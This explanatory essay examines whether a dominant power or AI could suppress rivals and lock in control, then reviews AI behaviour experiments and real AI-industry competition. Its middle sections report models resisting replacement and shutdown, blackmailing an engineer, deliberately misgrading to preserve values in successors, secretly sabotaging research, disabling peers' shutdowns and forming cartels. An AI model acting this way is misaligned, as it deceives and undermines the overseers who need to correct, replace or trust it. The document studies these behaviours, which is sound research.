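One reader disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, arguing that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a follower that needed six months to take apart a new machine would fall behind by what used to be 50 years of research. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing. The reader accepted this for followers with similar AI, but had in mind a leader whose AI was far ahead. Davidson thought copying might then be too slow, unless the followers could buy the leader's AI or had years to catch up later.

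A single company would find it harder than a country to keep rivals down. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later thought faster growth more plausible. Governments would also have obvious reasons to intervene.

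### Locking rivals out of space

A lead in technology may not last, because others can catch up once the leader has discovered everything useful. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by using it to take resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would still be far richer than the others even after they had learned all its technology.

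To take the whole solar system, a dominant country would first have to stop other countries from claiming a share. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the solar system or nearly all of it. If other countries expected it to take everything and use that against them, they would have a strong reason to act before it did.

Rivals could also escape into space and build up their own civilisation until it threatened the dominant institution, which is why Finnveden and colleagues include unauthorised space travel among the few things the institution must prevent. The institution could relax this ban if it had already claimed everything that others could reach. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to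 all the galaxies beyond it.

Distance may make these claims easy to keep. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that conflict in space mostly favours defenders. If so, whoever settles a star system first may be able to hold it indefinitely. But this would protect rivals as much as the leader. A single ship that escaped could found a colony that nobody could conquer, so the institution would have to stop such ships before they left.

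The institution's own colonies would be hard to supervise too. If a colony 1,000 light years away changed its goals, the institution would learn of it 1,000 years later, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each colony an exact copy of the original goals and a procedure for settling differences when two colonies meet. This plan depends entirely on the methods for preventing drift, since nobody would be close enough to correct a mistake quickly. An institution that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could settle a few nearby star systems and communicate with them at a delay of a few years.

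### Would it decay without competition?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticised MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, for mixing up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any values but its own, or competition among many independent groups might make the most successful values the most common. Only the first involves a dominant power that suppresses its rivals. In the second, everyone might end up putting growth above all else because groups that didn't had fallen behind, without anyone being in charge.

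Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that a world government, close coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop such competition. Well-defended star systems with many owners might therefore be as stable as a world under one ruler, even though the owners couldn't suppress each other.

Competition may also keep a society competent. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* argued that modern standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because countries adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise their living standards. The commenter warned that without such pressure, societies can quickly backslide or drift at random. A dominant AI with no rivals might likewise stop noticing its own mistakes.

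A dominant AI could guard against decline by restarting old copies and comparing their work with its own. It could also decline somewhat and stay dominant, since an institution that bans better AI only has to be better than anything it allows. But if it had also stopped learning, it might be unable to deal with a danger it had never seen before.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly make claims about what is feasible. They consider their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored values, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that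 a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments justify a probability of at least 20 per cent.

Natural disasters are one reason the argument relies on AI rather than humans. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural risks have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, the risk over a million years would be about 63 per cent. An AI civilisation could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive many of the worst disasters, such as a dust cloud that blocked the sun for years.

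The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) disputes Bostrom's statement that a singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence. The universe might run out of usable energy or tear itself apart, and no agency could prevent that. The objection is fair, but it gives a rival little hope of seeing the singleton fall before the universe ends. Finnveden and colleagues accept the same limit on how long an institution could last. They add that contact with an alien civilisation is probably billions of years away, so aliens are unlikely to end the institution much sooner.

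An institution might not need all this stability from the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first secure only ten years in power, but uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the government has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 stages, or about ten million years. It would almost certainly fall eventually, unless its chance of failure shrank quickly from one stage to the next.

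Rulers would have selfish reasons to seek lasting stability. If AI made political and technological change 100 times faster, someone with 50 years left to live would see 5,000 years' worth of wars and power shifts. Even a ruler who cared nothing about the distant future would therefore want much more stability than governments have today. Once the ruler had achieved that, adding more might take little extra effort.

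Finnveden and colleagues also give a general reason to expect lock-in. If the world has some fixed chance of entering a permanently stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. But the chance might not stay fixed, and the argument holds only if some states are permanent. A permanent state needn't involve suppression. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise by default if people stopped dying, technology stopped changing and AI served every goal equally well.

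In the 2008 essay, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. His estimate doesn't conflict with the figure of at least 20 per cent for a trillion-year society, because that figure is the chance that such a society is possible, and people might never build one.

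## How do AI systems treat rivals and replacements in tests?

Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can test whether today's AI systems act against rivals when they get the chance. Since late 2024, they have put language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) into simulated offices, markets and international crises to see how a model treats its planned replacement, another AI or a competitor. In these tests, models have blackmailed, lied and broken agreements, but they have also made special efforts to protect other AIs.

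It is much harder to say why. Four explanations predict a lot of the same behaviour:

- The model has a lasting goal, which it brings to every task and acts to protect. If so, the behaviour should survive changes in the wording and the story.
- The model is role-playing. Its training text contains many stories about machines that fight shutdown, and it continues the story it seems to be in.
- The model is following the prompt, which gave it a goal and perhaps stressed that the goal mattered above all. Without that wording, the behaviour should mostly disappear.
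- The model has a trained habit of winning. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, so a model may go for the best score in anything that looks like a contest.

The claim that an AI would keep itself in power assumes that the AI has a lasting goal. A model that attacks competitors because someone told it to win is better evidence for the claim that AI would keep its owners in power.

### Models that learn of their replacement

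In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". In the best-known scenario, a model discovers that an engineer plans to take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

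In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experiments, including this one, which covered 16 models. They point out that the scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models' stated justification was also their value to the company rather than their own survival. The reviewers rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability.

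It also notes that the self-preservation experiments tested only sudden crises, not slow preparation such as hiding abilities, gathering resources or heading off a threat long before it arrives. This is a serious gap in the evidence about rivals, because a power that suppresses them has to act early. The blackmail was also aimed at a human, and no model had to decide what to do about the replacement itself.

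Later work suggests that the prompts caused much of the scheming. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research by Google DeepMind on earlier findings of this kind. Many of the prompts had stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. When the researchers left out that emphasis, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. They noted that businesses hardly ever include such emphasis in their prompts. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the scheming rates of four older models to between 74 and 81 per cent.

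Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in December 2024 that models would scheme against the people overseeing them in pursuit of a goal. According to Uuk and colleagues, Apollo's researchers carefully considered other explanations but accepted that the models might have been superficially matching patterns, without any real strategy.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. It attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and says that later safety training failed to remove it. That safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no practice at using software tools.

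This counts against the idea that the behaviour is a trained habit of winning, since such a habit would have come from the later, reward-based stage. It fits role-play better, as does the effect of one remedy. When Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of this material resembled the test. Since the material removed so much of the behaviour, stories about AIs behaving badly may have helped to cause it.

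Anthropic also trained the model on scenarios much closer to the test, using examples in which it declined to sabotage a competing AI's work or prevent its own shutdown. This only reduced the rate of misconduct across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding an explanation of the model's values to each example reduced it to 3 per cent.

A perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. These results also come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some circumstances.

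### Shaping the next model

A model could resist replacement without threatening anybody, by influencing how its developers train its successor. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, when they asked models to grade another model's behaviour.

Each grader read one of 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to say whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied one sentence, which told the grader how the developer would use the grades.

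In one version, the model was told that transcripts marked as non-compliant would serve as examples of what future models should not do, so an honest grade would help train the refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 77 of 90 attempts. It did so in only 15 when told the opposite, so that an honest grade would protect the refusals, and in 25 when told neither. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same reversal cut the number of wrong grades from 67 to 3.

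This is the best evidence so far for a lasting preference. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated effect on future models must have changed the grades. Nobody had told the graders to protect anything, and there was nothing to win. The graders may still have been role-playing, since one wrote that the set-up seemed designed to manipulate its training.

But the preference was for refusing to help with things like surveillance, which is very different from wanting power, and Anthropic trains its models to have such values. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong grades, between 1 and 14 per cent, but the comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. When graders could decline to give a grade, the Claude models mostly did, although several still gave wrong grades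 in 4 to 27 per cent of attempts.

If graders did this in real training, a model's values could persist in its successors without any visible conflict, and the developers would wrongly think they had fully replaced the old model.

Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would interfere with research they disapproved of. In a fictional project at an AI company, the team planned to alter a model in a way that the AI agent working on the project had already objected to. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to interfere secretly, and it did so once. Nine models, including Kimi, interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their runs.

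Role-play is a stronger explanation here than in the grading experiment. The scenario gave the agent two months of history with the team and a record of its own protests, so a model that stayed in character would tend to keep protesting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. The researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the counts aren't a fair ranking of the models.

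### Protecting other AIs

In the grading experiment, models altered a grade to protect behaviour they approved of. Other experiments test whether a model will protect another AI itself. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song gave models routine jobs at a fictional AI company, such as assessing another model's work or managing its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The team did not mention preventing this in the prompt, and the model learned about its past dealings with the other AI from documents it came across.

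All eight models in the study protected the other AI at least some of the time, by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown or copying it to another computer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, and sometimes argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

This seems to be the opposite of what you would expect from the argument about rivals. When the models had an easy and apparently safe way to get rid of another AI, they often saved it, even when that interfered with the task their user had set. They still sometimes saved it, though less often, when their past dealings with it had gone badly.

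None of these peers was a rival, though. Even an uncooperative peer wasn't going to take the model's job, computing power or users, so the model gave up nothing by saving it. The results would be much harder to reconcile with the argument if models also protected an AI that was about to replace them.

Song's team lists role-play among the possible causes of the behaviour. One reason to take this seriously is that the fictional company was called OpenBrain, the name of the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario, so a model could have recognised the kind of story it was in. The prompts can't easily explain the behaviour, since Song told Kahn that they didn't stress the importance of the task. A habit of winning doesn't explain it either, because the models were failing at their assigned task.

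According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model with a general aversion to harm should also protect a human employee from dismissal, while one that felt solidarity with AIs might not. Song told Kahn that her team had not yet tested this.

Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when a peer AI was present, but in only 1 per cent without one. Some models reasoned that their partner needed them. If more capable systems behaved the same way, AIs might be harder to switch off in groups than alone, and people could not rely on one AI to police another.

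Outside laboratory scenarios, agents have also cooperated instead of competing. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were copies of a few models and had a common objective.

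Copies of an AI model don't always work well together, even when they try to. In coding simulations by Anthropic, a smaller proportion of the agents' contributions made it into the common project as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that kept this proportion high while its agents also shared code directly. The failures look like poor coordination, since nothing suggests the agents were trying to hold each other back.

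### Competing for customers

Models show less solidarity when they compete with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email each other, trade and send money. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to fix prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes behavior closer to suppression. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a customer dependent on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That resembles a leader who tolerates a weaker rival but keeps it weak. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

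The instructions explain much of this. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others. A price war that cost a model $500 and its competitor $800 would be a mistake if the goal were only to make money, but it would help the model finish ahead, because it would gain $300 on its competitor. A model given that goal has a reason to weaken its rivals even if it has no other motive.

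The game also ends after a year, so a model that makes its competitor dependent gains nothing beyond the final balance. The models may not have taken the harm seriously either, since Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says they knew they were in a simulation. It also says they behaved worse with competitors than alone, as one would expect if the contest itself prompted the behaviour.

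Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than earlier Claude models. Fable 5 then returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. A tendency that comes and goes between one company's releases is more likely to be a by-product of training than something every capable AI ends up with.

In a July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its competitors. This is a small-scale example of the commitment problem, because all three could have profited from higher prices but each gained by undercutting the others.

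In the competitive round, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Its broken promises didn't win it the contest, but one round is far too few to tell whether such tactics help. Opus 5 also averaged a record $11,182 over five runs without competitors, according to TechFeed, and some news reports wrongly give that figure as its balance in the contest.

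### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a simulation where rivals could destroy each other, not just ruin each other's profits as in a vending simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action that didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

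Eight of the 30 options involved some kind of concession, and no model ever chose one. A losing model might reduce the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. If AIs in a real conflict behaved like this, they would seldom reach bargains that left both sides better off than fighting.

Deadlines made a large difference to the results. Leaving aside games against copies of itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to represent an accident. Gemini chose all-out war once, and Claude never did.

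One game closely resembles the situation in which Powell expects a leader to attack. Claude led a declining power against a rising one. It announced a nuclear alert but then threatened strategic nuclear strikes instead. Its stated reason was that accepting the other side's gains would set off a chain of losses around the world.

A model can therefore produce the reasoning of a declining leader who fears a rival's future strength, but that doesn't mean the model has that fear. Payne's scenario told Claude that it led such a country, and Claude's training text presumably includes a lot of writing about the Cold War, so following the prompt and playing the role would together explain its answer. Claude also had no position to protect once the game ended. A habit of playing to win could plausibly explain GPT-5.2's late attacks, since a player who is about to lose has little to gain from restraint.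 Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the effect.

Other studies that Payne cites show that results depend heavily on the model and the framing. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were considerably more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that small changes in the scenario had large effects. In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this led to disaster. We would expect less variety if every capable system had the same drive to suppress rivals. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reasonably answer that models' goals are not yet consistent enough for this drive to appear.

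### What would show a model guarding its own position

In every experiment with a real rival, the prompt set up the competition, and models acted on preferences nobody had assigned only in experiments without a rival. A better test would give a model an ordinary task and a real rival.

Suppose a model runs a company's data analysis for several simulated months and keeps notes between sessions. The prompt doesn't mention winning, shutdown or any long-term goal. The company then starts using a second AI, and the model could quietly withhold data that the second AI needs. Withholding it would delay the model's own work, so a model that only wanted to follow instructions or score well would have no reason to do it. The model could also raise any objections openly with a manager.

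The researchers would run three versions of the test, 200 times each. In the first, the newcomer is improving quickly, has different goals from the model and may eventually take over its job. In the second, the newcomer has different goals but will never improve. In the third, it is improving but has the same goals as the model. If the model obstructed the newcomer in 60 runs of the first version and 10 of each of the others, the obvious explanation would be that it was protecting its goals against a future rival. If it did so in 60 runs of the first and third versions and 10 of the second, it would seem to be protecting its own position whatever the newcomer's goals. If it did so in 60 runs of every version, it might just tend not to share data.

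The pattern would also have to hold when the story and wording change, because a role-playing model might obstruct a newcomer in a story about office rivalry but not in a dry technical log. The grading experiment shows that such comparisons are practical, since changing one sentence was enough to separate two motives.

Withholding the data must also be bad for the user. If obstructing a newcomer helped the user, a model might do it out of excessive diligence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that they are transgressive.

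The biggest difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic finds significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and says the model doesn't always put it into words. A model that suspected a test might behave unusually well, or might misbehave because it thought the researchers wanted it to. Testing it in a real company, against a newcomer that people relied on, would be more convincing, but any sabotage could then do real harm. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous behaviours.

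## Do today's leaders in AI hold off their rivals?

Companies and governments already have real rivals, unlike the fictional ones in those experiments. So far, no company has stayed ahead of the others for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between then and the summer of 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest lead after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

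These figures make the contest look more open than it was. They count models, so a company that replaces its own leading model adds to the total. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, starts with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes moved the lead to another company. Some changes are also too small to measure reliably. GPT-5.4 Pro overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026 by 157.7 to 156.6, but Epoch AI's plausible range for each score is at least about eight points wide.

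In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. The same few companies keep taking the lead from each other. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. The United States has therefore held a lasting lead, but no single company has. Because several competing companies share that lead, nobody can use all of it against China unless the American government directs them.

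### Followers a few months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Once rivals have downloaded these open-weight models, a leader can't take them back. The models also show roughly how far behind the most advanced AI an outsider with good hardware has to be.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated this gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they looked for the most recent date when the best open-weight model then available would plausibly have matched the best model in the world. The gap averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

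Their test was lenient. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. Edwards and Emberson add that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

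Later figures are similar, but the measures differ too much to show a trend. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on computer security, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and found on 3 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. According to a Japanese summary of his analysis, Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model. It had grown because a month had passed without a better open model.

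People disagree about what such a short lead is worth. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The research firm RedMonk found that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026, according to the Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* in @IT. But OpenRouter's users are probably unusually willing to switch models.

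The economist Noah Smith makes the opposite case in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. If hackers use a very good model to attack a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, and a four-month-old model may not be enough. Both sides then have to keep paying for the best model available. Smith expects the same in litigation, trading and other fields where people compete directly. A small lead could therefore be very profitable, but only while it lasted, because these customers would be the first to leave a company that fell behind.

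### Keeping rivals away from the models

Companies mostly try to stay ahead by building better models, which is ordinary competition. A rough way to identify suppression is to ask whether a step would still be worthwhile if it did nothing to hold a rival back. Releasing a better model would be, because it attracts customers whatever happens to competitors, but refusing to sell to a competitor gives up revenue, so the company must have another reason for doing it.

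One such refusal is in OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. The rule is mainly aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The companies defend such rules much as people usually defend patents, arguing that if competitors could cheaply copy a model that cost billions of dollars to build, nobody would pay to build the next one. Critics answer that the same companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and that such rules stop customers from becoming competitors.

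The rule is hard to enforce. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI describes as similar to xAI's own. @IT explains that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so developers who object to distillation complain of breach of contract instead. Such a complaint is of limited use against a company in another country, or one that collects the model's answers through customers who don't reveal whom they work for.

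OpenAI went further in August 2026 and decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and was already training a model with Cursor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a different reason for the cut-off. OpenAI says it can't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies have broken contracts before, including one with Twitter after he bought it. It also says it has to be more careful about who uses GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. The contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed shutting off access on 12 November,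 which it says was the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the consultancy IDC, says that access to models has become a competitive instrument and that the withdrawal strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

The timing fits both readings. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even after it launched Codex, so wanting to weaken a competing coding tool can't be the whole explanation. But the sale both put Cursor under an owner that OpenAI distrusts and made it part of a company that builds competing models. The two motives would be easier to separate if Cursor had gone to a buyer with a similar record of broken contracts but no models of its own.

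Even on the less flattering reading, this is a mild form of suppression. The decision makes Cursor less convenient, but SpaceX can still buy other companies' models and train its own to compete with OpenAI's. IDC notes that programmers with their own OpenAI accounts can also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor.

### What governments have tried

Governments have gone much further. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible. The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department said it did this because China could use the chips to develop advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses.

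By the test above, these controls are suppression, because American companies lose sales and the government gains only if China ends up with less computing power than it otherwise would. China's government describes them as an attempt to hold back the country's development. The controls may still be justified, since a state may have good reasons to keep weapons technology from an adversary.

It is unclear how well US export controls on advanced chips work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was held back by the chip embargo, not by a lack of money. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 because he thought they had pushed Chinese companies into developing their own chips, though Nvidia would also sell far more chips without the controls. Chinese models are still only months behind the leading models,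 but nobody knows how close they would be if their developers could buy any chips they wanted.

Washington later loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government got 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026, but Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in 2025 that selling China weaker chips would make its developers depend on American technology. That reasoning resembles Claude Fable 5's plan in the vending simulation to make a competitor rely on it for supplies.

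The American government has also considered acting against Chinese models themselves. According to @IT, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The White House suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models.

American companies objected at once. Huang published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, including Microsoft, IBM and Dell. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories, though Google and OpenAI signed a day later. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack safeguards against misuse, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology. A ban would also have removed cheaper competitors such as Kimi K3, which costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8.

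Many of the signatories also had commercial reasons, since they sell hardware or build products on open models. China's developers competed with a few American companies but supplied many others, so a government that wanted to shut them out had to overcome opposition from its own industry.

### Does AI help a government hold off its own people?

A government's own population can be a rival, since it might remove the government from power. The best evidence on whether AI helps against this kind of rival comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments there buy more facial recognition technology after unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

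They measured unrest using a database of events compiled from news reports, in which they found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police or other public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

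They then compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial-recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, that is roughly 18 more incidents and 0.7 more contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and most in the quarter after it, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

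Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues looked at days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, when conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Apart from its effect on unrest, a thunderstorm gives the police no reason to order facial-recognition software three months later. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

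It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places that buy the most facial recognition often have the most unrest, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. In a prefecture with average purchases, an increase of one standard deviation in weather favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture whose past purchases were one standard deviation higher, the extra technology cut that effect by a quarter, to 0.69.

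This estimate is imprecise. With all controls included, the 95 per cent margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. In average weather, higher past purchases made hardly any difference to unrest. But when agencies had bought facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

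The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. Prefectures that buy AI might simply be better run, but facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference. Past unrest by itself made no clear difference either, and the result hardly changed when they took police hiring into account. They couldn't assign the technology at random, so some other difference between the prefectures might still explain part of the effect. Their measure of unrest also depends on what journalists reported, though they point out that China's censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest.

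Officials spent more on control soon after being challenged, which is direct evidence that they actively maintain their power. It is much weaker evidence that AI keeps a regime in power, because a local protest over unpaid wages seldom threatens the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI so far.

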